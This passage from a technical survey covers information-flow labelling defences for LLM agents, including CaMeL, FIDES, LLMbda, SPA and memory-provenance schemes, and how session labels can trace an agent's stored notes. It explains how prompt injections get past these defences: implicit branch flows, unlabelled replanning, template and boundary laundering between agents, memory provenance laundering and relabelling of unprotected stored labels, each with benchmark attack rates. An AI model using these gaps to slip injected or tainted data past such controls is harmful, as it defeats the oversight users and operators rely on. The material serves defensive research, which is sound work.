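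| After line 4 | `skip` is True, label ∅ | `skip` is False, label ∅ |

If the note contains "flaky", line 3 changes `keep` and labels it. Line 4 then does nothing, so `skip` still has the empty label from line 2. If the note does not contain "flaky", line 3 does nothing, so `keep` has no label, and line 4 changes `skip` under an unlabelled condition. In both cases, `skip` has no label and contains no copied word, yet it ends up True exactly when the note contains "flaky". Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, trace this example to J. S. Fenton's 1974 work and to Denning.

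One remedy is to analyse the program before it runs and label every variable that either branch could change. Another is to stop the program when it is about to change an unlabelled variable inside a labelled branch. This would stop the four-line program at line 3 whenever the note contains "flaky". Stopping it would reveal one bit about the note, and would also change the agent's behaviour when an investigator wanted only to observe it.

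### CaMeL: a plan written before the data arrives

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which builds on a pattern that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern divides the agent between two language models. One plans and can call tools but never sees untrusted data, while the other reads untrusted data but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) explains why this separation is insufficient. An attacker who cannot change the plan may still change the data passed to a correctly chosen tool call, such as the address on an email. CaMeL therefore also labels the data.

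Suppose the user in session 2 asks the agent to write release.yml and follow any advice in notes.md about tests. CaMeL would proceed as follows.

1. The planning model receives the request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a program in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes = read_file("notes.md")
skip  = ask_model("Do these notes advise skipping the test?", notes, bool)
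if skip:
    steps = "build, publish"
else:
    steps = "build, integration test, publish"
write_file("release.yml", steps)
```

2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the text of notes.md in `notes` along with two pieces of information, which CaMeL calls capabilities: the sources of the value and the people who may read it.

3. The interpreter passes the question and the notes to the model without tools, which has to answer true or false. Text in the notes can make that answer wrong, but it cannot add a step to the program.

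4. The interpreter carries the sources forward. `skip` inherits them from `notes`, and `steps` inherits them from the condition, whichever branch runs.

5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is an ordinary Python function. It receives the tool, the arguments and their capabilities, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call with a reason. One policy might refuse to e-mail private data to someone who may not read it.

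Such policies can express conditions that comparing labels cannot, but *SPA* (2026) points out that the guarantee then depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

To track persistence, CaMeL would list "session 1" as a source of `notes`. The label would then carry over to `steps` and to the call that writes release.yml, so the interpreter would have a record connecting the missing test to session 1.

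### Task success and token costs

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, banking, the messaging service Slack and travel booking. It also contains prompt injections that try to divert the agent. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, reprint CaMeL's own results for two models:

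| Model | Workspace | Banking | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 81.4% | 62.5% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 52.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |

The percentages correspond to whole numbers of attack trials but not of user tasks, so they appear to measure success while the agent is under attack. Their averages, weighted by number of trials, are about 76% for o4-mini-high and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

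Other researchers have measured lower success. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that an adapted version of CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 attack-free tasks and blocked all 629 attacks. Garby and colleagues ran the banking tasks three times each with GPT-5.2, and CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 with them on. Success therefore depends heavily on the model and the policies, so no single figure describes how much tracking reduces it. An investigator who records labels without blocking anything would avoid the failures caused by the policies, but would still need a planner that can write a workable program without seeing the data.

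*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with the defence as with no defence. On 17 computer-use tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that the planner accounted for most of the cost. Its plans were long because they had to cover in advance the different ways the navigation might go.

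### Label creep in a shared context

Costa and colleagues start with an ordinary agent, whose model sees every tool result. The model processes its context as one stream of tokens, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes, so their basic planner gives the whole context the join of the labels on all its messages, and gives the model's output the label of the context:

```
L(output) = L(message 1) ⊔ L(message 2) ⊔ ... ⊔ L(message n)
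```

Each new message can raise this label but cannot lower it, an effect known as label creep. Suppose an agent reads ten files, each from a different earlier session, and after each one writes a one-line summary that depends only on the file just read. The summary of file 1 gets the label {1}, the summary of file 2 gets {1, 2}, and the last one gets all ten sessions. The ten summaries carry 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 session marks, of which 10 are correct and 45 are over-tainting, the language-model version of dependence explosion.

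In a security system, label creep also blocks useful work, because the label "can quickly become too restrictive" (*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, 2026).

In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, turning policies on lowered the basic planner's success rate from 75% to 37% in the workspace setting, from 98.8% to 37.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 20% in Slack. The rate did not fall in travel, where many of the tools could run in an untrusted context.

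### FIDES: keeping data out of the context

Costa and colleagues built FIDES to reduce this problem. It checks each tool result before the model sees it. If part of the result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a separate model without tools answer a question about the contents, and FIDES puts the answer in a new variable. If the main model needs to read a variable, it calls a tool named `inspect`, which raises the context's label from then on.

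FIDES could keep the text of each of the ten files in its own variable and have the separate model summarise it. Each summary would then carry only its own session's label, making 10 marks in total. If the agent inspected file 3 before summarising it, the seven later summaries would also carry the label {3}, making 17.

FIDES labels the decision to call a tool separately from the tool's arguments. If an agent passes on a note from session 1 without reading it, the argument carries the label {1} but the decision does not. If the agent reads the note and then decides to send a fixed greeting, both carry {1}, because the model wrote the greeting in a context that contained the note. An investigator could use the separate labels to tell whether session 1 might have affected the decision to call the tool or only the arguments.

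A label can also record the type of an answer. A true-or-false answer carries at most one bit, so a FIDES policy may accept it where it would refuse free text from the same source. This is a sensible defense against prompt injection because an attacker can't fit an instruction into one bit. But a single bit that persists across sessions can still have a large effect, such as removing the integration test from every later release.

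With policies on, FIDES completed 59% of workspace tasks, 52.5% in banking, 47.6% in Slack and 41% in travel, an average of 8% more than the basic planner. No real attack succeeded against either system. Many of the remaining task failures were intended. For example, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also how an agent uses its own notes.

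### "Written by session 1" in each design

All these designs can represent a session label. The basic planner and FIDES would use {1} as an integrity label, and CaMeL would list session 1 among a value's sources. The table shows how the designs apply to three sessions of the example if stored data arrives with correct labels and readme.md has no label. The memory entry that session 4 retrieves has the label {1, 2, 3}.

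| What the session did | Depends on session 1 | Basic planner | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 2 left the test out of release.yml | yes | {1} | {1} | {1} |
| Session 5 fixed a typo in readme.md | no | {1} | ∅ if it never inspects notes.md | ∅ |
| Session 4 did not open the test report | yes | {1, 2, 3} on its reply | {1, 2, 3} on its reply if it inspects the entry | no tool call to check |

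CaMeL clears session 5 because the corrected text depends on readme.md and not on `notes`. FIDES clears it if the contents of notes.md stay in their variable. Costa and colleagues report a similar case in a banking task, where the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the transaction by its amount and never inspected the hidden subject line, so the context kept its trusted label.

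Because of session 1, the agent does not open the report in session 4. A CaMeL plan might check whether the memory entry says the project tests its releases, and open the report only if it does. The entry does not say this, so the interpreter skips the branch, and no policy runs because there is no tool call. The result of the check keeps its label, and an investigator with the saved plan and its values could work out what happened. The basic planner labels the session's reply because it labels everything the model produces after reading the entry, but the same rule wrongly labels session 5.

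These results also depend on the agent treating its notes as data, but harnesses such as OpenClaw insert notes into the context window before the agent acts. If session 1 edited one of those notes, a FIDES context would start with the label {1}, and FIDES would no longer hide other data with that label. CaMeL's planner would have to either work without the notes or receive them as trusted text, in which case their influence on the plan would be unlabelled.

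### Flows that CaMeL's interpreter misses

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter labels a variable only in the branch that runs, which makes it vulnerable to the four-line program above. In their version, the hidden value is a customer's bank balance, and the program sends an e-mail if an apparently public variable is true. CaMeL allows this program, although it would block one that sent the e-mail directly from a branch on the balance.

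CaMeL has another gap outside its interpreter, in the ordinary Python loop that asks the planner for a new plan when one fails. The new plan starts without labels, although the planner wrote it in response to error messages from the last attempt. CaMeL censors those messages to limit what they reveal, but without a formal guarantee. An attacker who can repeat the process could extract a secret one bit at a time. In session 2, an unexpected entry in notes.md could make the first plan fail and so influence the second, which would carry no session label.

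Garby and colleagues also report that inserting an untrusted value into a string template makes the result trusted. A plan that built the text of release.yml this way could lose the untrusted label, even though the flow is explicit, which is the easiest kind to track.

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the plan runs. It turns the plan into a finite-state model that includes both branches of every condition, then uses a standard verification program to test whether any path breaks a rule. For session 4, the model would contain the branch in which the agent opens the report. CaMeLoT ranks data by four levels of trust, so it would need different labels to identify sessions. It also simplifies loops, which can make it reject safe plans.

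### Proving that an unlabelled result is independent

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that labels the conversation with the model as well as ordinary values. Sending a labelled value to the model raises the conversation's label, and the model's replies inherit that label. LLMbda blocks writes to an unlabelled conversation from inside a labelled branch. To keep the main conversation unlabelled, a program can process a note in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy.

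Every program in the LLMbda language satisfies a property called noninterference, and a computer has checked the proof. Applied to session labels, this means that if two starting states differ only in data labelled {1} and every run finishes, all results without session 1 in their labels have the same probabilities in both cases. A result whose label omits session 1 therefore did not depend on that session's data, as long as LLMbda tracked all the data and nobody removed a label by hand. A label that includes session 1 shows only that the result may have depended on it.

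The guarantee is weaker if some runs never finish or LLMbda stops them. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities of a visible result q from the two starting states, and let d(μ) and d(ν) be the probabilities that a run does not finish. Then

```
1/2 × Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)|  ≤  ( d(μ) + d(ν) ) / 2
```

The left side is the statistical distance between the two sets of results. If 4% of runs with the note and 2% of runs without it fail to finish, the distance is at most 3%.

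Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee for FIDES, which covers explicit flows but not information revealed by the sequence of tool calls. They argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read secret data. LLMbda covers both kinds of flow, but a program can use the `endorse` instruction to relabel untrusted data as trusted without weakening the protection of secrets. Garby and colleagues' LLMbda agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 and, across three models, resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both failures, the task was to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced.

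Disabling `endorse` reduced the number of successful runs with Qwen3.7-plus from 36 to 30 of 48. The tasks that needed it included reading a file and acting on it. An investigator needs the label most in those cases, but endorsing the data would remove it. However, each endorsement is an explicit instruction in the program, so the investigator could log it and keep the session label separately. The proof also assumes that all data sources are inside the program, but a working agent's files are outside it.

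### When text enters the conversation

CaMeL can attach a label to a variable because its interpreter controls the variable. Odersky and colleagues point out that the label disappears when the value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text, for example through a printed result or a summary. If a CaMeL agent reports what notes.md recommends and the user then asks for a release file, the recommendation may reach the new planner as part of the conversation, with no label linking it to session 1. A label on the whole context, as in the basic planner that Costa and colleagues compared with FIDES, would survive this step but be less precise.

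TACIT keeps protected text out of the agent's conversation. The agent writes programs in Scala 3, a language whose compiler can check which capabilities a piece of code uses. Here a capability is an object that gives code permission to do something, such as write to a file or use the network. Protected text arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`, and the agent may process it only with functions that hold no capabilities. The compiler rejects any program that breaks this rule before it runs. If the agent prints the wrapped text, the user sees the contents but the agent sees only asterisks. A separate, trusted model can read the text, but its answer stays in the wrapper.

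Odersky and colleagues tested two models with 131 trials each, which included prompt injections and direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%.

A similar wrapper could mark text from session 1. An agent could have the trusted model turn the wrapped notes into a wrapped release file without losing the mark. But the agent could not read the notes to decide what to do next, which is the main reason for keeping them. The compiler's guarantee also does not cover external commands the agent starts, such as the script that copies release.yml into the template.

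*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) takes a less strict approach. An agent can give untrusted data to a second agent, which may still use any tools its labels allow. The result comes back with a label, and the first agent has to raise its own label to read it. This preserves the label when an agent reads the text, but it causes label creep.

### Passing labelled values between agents

Labels can also disappear when one agent calls another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrates this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent had to get information about job applicants from a database agent and ask a notification agent to send a summary on Slack. The database contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address. Neither the coordinator's planner nor the database agent's planner saw this instruction, and their plans stayed the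 same. But the coordinator put the summary into the text of its request to the notification agent, which treated the request as coming from a trusted user. The notification agent's planner read the instruction and added the e-mail to its plan.

Each agent plans from its own context, so text that the sender holds as labelled data can reach the receiver as an unlabelled instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. A note can lose its label in the same way when one session writes it and another loads it as an instruction.

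The multi-CaMeL extension splits each request into a message and a set of variables. The message contains the instructions and may not depend on any tool output. The variables carry the data, along with its sources and permitted readers, and the receiving planner does not see their contents. For the notification agent, the message would contain the instruction to send the supplied content to the supplied recipient, and a variable would hold the summary.

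Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each of five models, using a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

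Multi-CaMeL still lets data determine which branch of an existing plan runs, so an omission like session 4's could go unrecorded too. It also relies on one agent calling another directly, because the call carries the labels. In the six-session example, session 1 ends before session 2 starts, and only the file connects them. FIDES keeps its variables and their labels in the planner's memory, which does not pass to the next session. *SPA* addresses this problem.

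## Keeping labels when data is stored and read again

When a FIDES session ends, the text the agent saved remains in a file or database, but its labels disappear with the planner's memory. While session 1 is running, the label {1} records that the sentence about the flaky test came from that session. The harness then writes the sentence to notes.md and shuts down. Session 2 opens an ordinary text file with nothing in it to show which session wrote the sentence. For the label to reach session 2, one program has to store it beside the sentence and another has to read it back.

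Cai and colleagues' tracker saves its whole record of labels at the end of one session and loads it in a later one. In their confidential forecast example, this record connects the report on day 4 to the document from day 1.

A label returns correctly only if four conditions hold:

- Something binds the label to the content. If a harness files the label under the name notes.md and someone replaces the file, the old label attaches to the new text.
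- The store keeps the label with the content through restarts, backups and moves.
- The program that reads the content also restores the label. A shell command that prints notes.md returns only the text, even if the label is still on the disk.
- The agent that writes the content cannot change the label. Otherwise, a session under an outsider's control could remove its own number from everything it wrote.

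Ouyang and Hou criticise Cai and colleagues' design for failing the last condition. The design does not protect the saved labels cryptographically, so an attacker who can write to the memory store can relabel entries.

*PerMIT* (2026), a design for secure agent memory, makes every stored entry unchangeable. The system can create a trusted copy of an untrusted entry only after displaying the entry and receiving confirmation. The original stays untrusted. The copy should keep the original's session label, because confirming an entry doesn't change which session wrote it.

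### Where to write the label, and what strips it

A memory store usually keeps each text with a set of named fields, so a harness can add a field that lists sessions. This field survives restarts, and the store returns it with the entry. It is lost when a program handles only the text, for example by exporting all entries to a plain text file.

A program can also drop the field while reorganising the store. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at IBM that involved no attacker. The software has a language model extract short lessons from an agent's past runs and then merge near-duplicates into guidelines. Each guideline has a count of the lessons behind it, which the software later uses to choose guidelines for the agent. An early version rebuilt each merged guideline's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything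 else, including the count and a tag that another team relied on.

The software now checks that the counts have the same total before and after merging. A similar check for session labels would require every session named on an input to appear on at least one output. This would catch a dropped field but not a label attached to the wrong guideline. The language model lists the lessons it merged, and Jayaram and colleagues found that it sometimes listed the same lesson twice.

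Linux can store labels for ordinary files in extended attributes, which are small named values attached to a file's inode. Unlike Agent-Warden's marks, they are on the disk and survive a restart. Renaming a file keeps them, but the standard copy command drops them by default. Many programs save a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the old one, which loses the attributes unless the program copies them. Anyone who can write to a file can also change its ordinary attributes, so an agent with shell access could delete the label on a file it wrote. Linux also has protected attributes that only an administrator can change, but these don't help if the agent has administrator rights.

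A version-control system such as Git stores each version of a project's files in a commit that records who made the change. A harness can keep a separate record of which session wrote which lines in each commit.

| Operation | Memory-store field | Extended file attribute | Version-control record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Survives if the program copies the fields too | A plain `cp` drops it; `cp -a` keeps it | Still refers to the original; a hash of the content can identify an exact copy |
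| Editing | Survives if the update leaves the field alone | Survives an edit in place; often disappears when a program replaces the file | Unchanged lines keep their record; new lines need a new one |
| Exporting | A plain text export drops it | E-mail and Git drop it; `tar` needs a special option to keep it | Disappears if someone sends the files without the records |

A label that remains after an edit can be wrong. If someone deletes the sentence about the flaky test from notes.md, an attribute on the whole file still names session 1. A record for each line would avoid this problem, because the deleted line's record would no longer apply to anything in the file.

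### Linking lines of code to conversations

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is an open format for such records. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a request for comments. For release.yml in the example, the main contents of a record might be:

```
file           release.yml
revision       a1b2c3
conversation   (address of session 2's conversation)
contributor    ai
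lines          4 to 9
content hash   5d41e0c7
```

The contributor may be a human, an AI, a mixture of the two or unknown. The line numbers refer to the file as it was in the recorded commit. To find the origin of a line, the investigator therefore uses the version-control system's "blame" command to find the commit that last changed the line, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line.

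The optional content hash is a short code computed from the text in the range. If the same lines later appear elsewhere in the file or in another file, their hash will match, but changing a single character breaks the match. Cursor's examples use a type of hash designed for speed, which cannot prove that nobody tampered with the text.

Some ordinary operations, such as rebasing, break the link between a record and its commit. Rebasing reapplies commits to a different starting point and gives each a new identifier. Cursor lets toolmakers decide how to handle this and where to store the records. The open-source tool agentdiff identifies each record by its own random number, so the record keeps its identity when the commit's identifier changes. It also signs each record so that readers can detect later alterations.

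Cognition (2026), another maker of coding agents, supports the format and notes that companies in the field had each already invented an address for a conversation. In April 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks reported early interest in the format, and its *Agent Trace* (2026) rates it "Assess".

Agent Trace records who wrote a line but not what the writer had read. The record for release.yml identifies session 2. To trace it back to session 1, an investigator has to open session 2's conversation and find where the agent read notes.md, which is impossible if the harness has deleted that conversation. A session label stores all the ancestor sessions with the data, so the investigator doesn't need old transcripts to find them.

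### What happened to FIDES's label between sessions

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when FIDES's labels do not outlast the session. They wrote documents that looked like company policies and put them in a memory store shared by several agents. Each document led agents to include in their reports an identifier, such as a customer number, that they were supposed to leave out. The researchers paired each of the 22 documents with each of five models and ran all 110 pairs through two sessions.

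FIDES kept its label during the first session and blocked the attack there in nearly every case. Ahad and colleagues report that FIDES had lost the label by the second session in 101 of 110 pairs, and that the attack succeeded in all 101. Their detailed results show that the label was missing from the store in all 110 pairs, but the nine outside the 101 were uninformative because the document caused no harm in either session.

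Their own method writes the label "external" into the store's metadata when someone uploads a document. The label was still there in all 110 pairs, and the method blocked the attack in 107.

Ahad and colleagues ran the test to support a competing method, and they acknowledge that FIDES was not designed to carry labels between sessions. FIDES erases its labels at the end of each run, as Ouyang and Hou also note, so the loss was predictable. The test confirms that losing the labels matters in practice, but it does not show that FIDES fails at its intended task.

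The figure of 107 reflects the effect of a text filter as well as the label. When an agent retrieves a document labelled "external", the filter searches the text for phrases such as "must include the field" and removes them. The label only decides whether the filter runs. In a separate set of 55 trials, the label always persisted, but the method did not always stop the attack. It stopped all 24 attacks that used financial documents. With health records, it stopped 13 of 15 for two models and only 1 of 16 for two others. Ahad and colleagues explain that the latter two models inferred the forbidden identifiers from other text that had built up in earlier outputs, even after the filter had removed the instruction.

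The agents write their reports back to the shared store, but the method labels only what people upload from outside. If an agent summarises a labelled document, the summary enters the store as internal text. Ahad and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### How condensing a memory changes its apparent source

When a language model condenses a session into a few short memories, it can keep a claim but drop its source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* gives the example of a web page that says to resume a workflow called PM-A011 for future monitor setup. The model may store this as "user workflow memory: resume PM-A011 when handling monitor setup". In a later session, this memory looks like a record of how the user works, although the user never said so.

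The experiments measured how often this happened in 96 cases built from AgentDojo's tools. Six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, wrote the memories. The models were told to write helpful memories but not to keep track of sources. Between 95.8% and 100% of the memories presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. The later attack succeeded in only 5% to 49% of cases, so an agent often did not act on a memory with a false source.

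In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same failure in larger and newer models, but at a much lower rate. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user stated a fact, and in the other, the same fact came from a source without the user's authority, such as a tool's output. They tested seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories gave the claim more authority than its source warranted. In the remaining combination, the model stored none of the claims.

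On average, the models stored a claim with too much authority in 17.8% of cases. But they stored only 26% of these claims, so about two thirds of the stored ones had too much authority. That proportion was almost the same when Zhan and colleagues required the models to store the claim. The models then stored 83.5% of the claims and gave too much authority to 55.8% of all claims. When the instructions also required the model to preserve the speaker, the uncertainty and any endorsement, the rate fell to 9.9%.

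Better instructions therefore help, but an agent may still disregard a source that is named only in the text of a memory. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested agents on memories such as "Alice's clearance is admin". They granted access at the same rate, 81%, whether the memory gave no source, said that a user "states" the claim, or falsely cited a "system of record". They never granted access when the memory said that a user "thinks" the claim is true. The agents responded to how confident the memory sounded and ignored the source it named.

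### No more authority than the least trusted source

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* therefore keeps the source in metadata that the model cannot edit. An ordinary program assigns it according to the channel through which the information arrived. The six levels of trust are, from lowest to highest, unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Each claim in a memory may have no more authority than the least trusted observation that supports it:

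```
authority(claim)  ≤  lowest authority among its supporting observations
```

Suppose an agent stores a memory that the user likes aisle seats and that the agent should book them through a certain website. If the user stated the preference but the website recommendation came from a web page, the preference has the authority of user history and the recommendation has only external authority. The agent may use both as context, but a purchase requires user-confirmed support, so the recommendation cannot authorise one. Only a recorded confirmation for the same user, action and target can raise the recommendation's authority.

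With intact metadata, this rule stopped every unauthorised high-risk action in the tests. When the researchers deleted 20% of the source metadata, the system treated those memories as unknown and became too cautious. It still blocked every attack, but the success rate for legitimate actions fell to 81%. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The researchers did not run FIDES or CaMeL for comparison.

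The corresponding rule for session labels is the union rule described earlier. As with trust, it is hard to decide which observations support the claim. The system uses explicit references to memories where they exist, and otherwise matches details such as addresses and account names. If the match is ambiguous, it uses the lowest authority among all the candidates.

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a set of tests for attacks through memory, avoids this decision by labelling the whole session. Once a session reads tainted data, it stays tainted, and every memory it writes from then on gets a permanent taint label. The harness maintains the labels outside the memory system, so the rule works with all four types of memory in the tests. The paper proves that under this rule an attack cannot pass from one session to another through memory. Applied to session labels, the rule would cause the label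 creep described earlier, because an agent that retrieved one memory from session 1 would pass {1} on to every memory it wrote afterwards.

*AgentKernel* (2026) instead gives each memory its own label, so that label creep does not make most of the memory unusable. These more precise labels are only as accurate as the system's record of which inputs went into each memory.

### SPA: stored values that the planner does not see

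*SPA* handles this by having the agent write a full plan before it sees any data, so the plan shows which inputs go into each result. CaMeL does this too, but SPA also stores the results with their labels for later requests. Suppose a user asks the agent for the details of an invoice from Acme on Monday, then asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. The invoice contains an attacker's account number. SPA would proceed as follows.

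1. On Monday, the planner receives the request and writes a plan to find the invoice and extract the details. It also writes a short description of the purpose and expected meaning of each result. No tool has run yet, so the description can't contain text from the invoice.

2. A checking program works out the label of each result from the plan. The invoice comes from outside, so its details receive a low trust label.

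3. SPA runs the plan and stores the value, its label and its description separately under one reference.

4. On Tuesday, the planner sees that a result described as the details of the Acme invoice exists, along with its data format. It does not see the account number or the label. It writes a plan to retrieve the result and pass it to the payment tool.

5. The checking program restores the stored label. If the retrieval is inside a branch, it adds the label of the branch's condition. The payment tool requires trusted data, so the program rejects the plan before any step runs.

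The checking program follows both branches of every condition, and SPA does not request a new plan if one fails. SPA therefore avoids the unlabelled replanning that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL.

The Tuesday plan fails even if the invoice is genuine, because the rule depends on where the account number came from, not on whether it is correct. An investigator interested only in persistence could use {1} as the stored label and let the plan run. The payment's label would then link it to session 1.

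The stored label covers only values in SPA's own store. If a plan writes release.yml to disk, the file has no label. When a later plan reads it, SPA gives the contents a fixed label that depends on the file-reading tool and its inputs. That label could mark the text as untrusted, but it would not show which session wrote the file.

### Tasks split into several requests

AgentDojo clears the agent's stored data after each task, so it cannot test whether results survive from one request to the next. *SPA* therefore introduces AgentDojo-MQ, which splits each of the 97 tasks into two to five turns. The researchers drew a graph of the results that each task produces and uses, and a program cut the graph where a later step needed an earlier result. A language model then wrote a request for each turn, and the researchers reviewed the wording. The graph provides the known correct answer for which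 earlier turns each request depends on.

They compared five versions of SPA, all using the small model GPT-5.4-nano. In two of them, the planner could not see the installed tools, and SPA completed only 12.6% and 9.7% of tasks without attacks, mainly because it often failed to match the planned tools to installed ones. The table shows the other three versions, and "flow rules" in it means the check that rejects plans according to their labels.

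| | Planner sees stored values, no flow rules | Planner sees descriptions, no flow rules | Planner sees descriptions, flow rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without attacks | 65.9% | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Earlier result retrieved, if one was available | 92.9% | 95.4% | 89.9% |
| Earlier result retrieved, counting unavailable results as failures | 76.1% | 80.1% | 73.4% |
| Successful attacks | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

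Hiding the stored values from the planner lowered task success by only 3.4 percentage points, while enforcing the flow rules lowered it by another 27.2 points. Most of the rejected plans passed outside data to a tool that required trusted input, and many legitimate tasks need to do this.

The retrieval rates are high partly because the main measure leaves out cases in which the earlier turn stored nothing. Counting those cases as failures lowers the rate to 80.1% without flow rules and 73.4% with them. Both measures count a retrieval as successful if the plan fetches any result from the correct earlier turn. They show whether SPA preserved a path between the turns, but don't establish that the later answer depended on the earlier result.

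The attack results provide little evidence about delayed effects. Fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded even when the planner could see the stored values and no flow rules applied, so there were almost no successful attacks for the labels to prevent. With the rules on, AgentDojo's count of successful attacks included two runs in which SPA had rejected the plan. The researchers acknowledge that the attack they used barely tests poisoned memory. The turns of a task also share their chat history, so the test is closer to one long session than to several separate ones.

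### Stored labels in the six-session example

Suppose the harness stores session labels in file attributes and memory-store fields. Whenever an agent writes something, the harness combines the labels on everything in the agent's context and adds the current session's number. The scheduled script runs outside the harness and copies release.yml with plain `cp`.

| Data | Label with an unbroken record | Label after the plain copy |
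|---|---|---|
| notes.md after session 1 | {1} | {1} |
| release.yml | {1, 2} | {1, 2} |
| template | {1, 2} | none |
| memory entry from session 3 | {1, 2, 3} | {3} |
| session 4's output | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {3, 4} |

A single copy removes sessions 1 and 2 from the labels of everything that follows. The label {3} on the memory entry is especially misleading because it looks complete. An investigator searching for session 1 would find session 2 but miss sessions 3 and 4, as with the log of the agents' own tool calls. The search would also find session 5, because notes.md was in that session's context when it edited readme.md. Session 6 would correctly have only its own number.

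Copying with `cp -a` would keep the attribute, but someone would have to make the same change in every script that handles the agent's files. A harness could instead keep a table of file hashes and their labels. When session 3 opened the template, the harness would hash it, find the entry for release.yml and restore {1, 2}. This works only if the two files are identical, so it would fail if the script filled in a version number. Hashes of individual line ranges, as in Agent Trace, could still identify the unchanged parts, but hashes of short passages can produce false matches because two sessions may independently write the same common line.

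The system-call log described earlier records that the script read release.yml and then wrote the template, so the harness could label the template {1, 2} without matching text, even if the script had changed every line. This requires the log to cover the script as well as the agents.

If the harness has neither a hash nor a log, it can mark the template as "unknown", much as the memory system above does when source metadata is missing. The memory entry would then have the label {unknown, 3}. An investigator would know the record was incomplete and could look for the program that wrote the template.

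## Carry-over: judging what a model took from what it read

An agent might retrieve twenty memories and then write a new one. The harness can store a label with the new memory, but its log doesn't show which of the twenty the model used. Copying all twenty labels over-taints the new memory if the model used only some of them, and copying none leaves no record of where its content came from.

Under the union rule, the number of false ancestors grows with every rewrite. If the model uses two of the twenty memories it reads each time, a new memory has at most four true ancestors two steps back, but the rule can list 400.

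In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often the union rule is wrong in ordinary programs. They collected prompts that open-source programs send to language models and had models answer them. Three large language models then judged whether each input was copied or reworded in the answer, or determined a decision in it. For 12% to 14% of the inputs, they found none of these. The union rule is therefore right about most inputs in these prompts, probably because a programmer put each one there for a purpose. A memory search, by contrast, returns whatever resembles the query, so an agent's context may well contain a larger share of unused text.

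*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls passing labels through a language model an open problem, and suggests labeling each output with how much information it carries about each input. MemLineage estimates something similar whenever an agent writes a memory. NeuroTaint looks for the sources behind an action once the agent has taken it.

### What MemLineage records

Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage stores each memory with its writer, the time, a hash of the context, a trust level, and a list of parent memories with a weight for each. The writer signs all of this with its private key, so changing a parent or a trust level afterwards invalidates the signature.

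MemLineage also adds a hash of each signed entry to an append-only Merkle log, which combines all the hashes into one root value. Altering an old entry would change the root. Deleting a memory adds a deletion marker and leaves the original hash in place, so a later session can't hide that a deleted memory existed.

A signature shows who wrote an entry but not what the writer had read. If an agent summarises a misleading web page, the summary has a valid signature from the agent. MemLineage therefore also builds a graph, with an edge from memory p to memory c if p was in the context window when the model wrote c. Each edge has a weight between 0 and 1, which can come from one of three methods:

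- Equal weights: every memory in the context gets a weight of 1, which amounts to the union rule.
- A judging model: a second language model scores how much each memory influenced the new one.
- Attention: MemLineage adds up the attention that the model paid to each memory while writing. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens, and reading it requires access to the model's internals.

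### The riskiest strong parent

MemLineage ranks each memory's risk from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external). A new memory inherits the highest risk among its strong parents, meaning those whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

```
risk(c) = highest risk(p) among parents p with w(p, c) > τ
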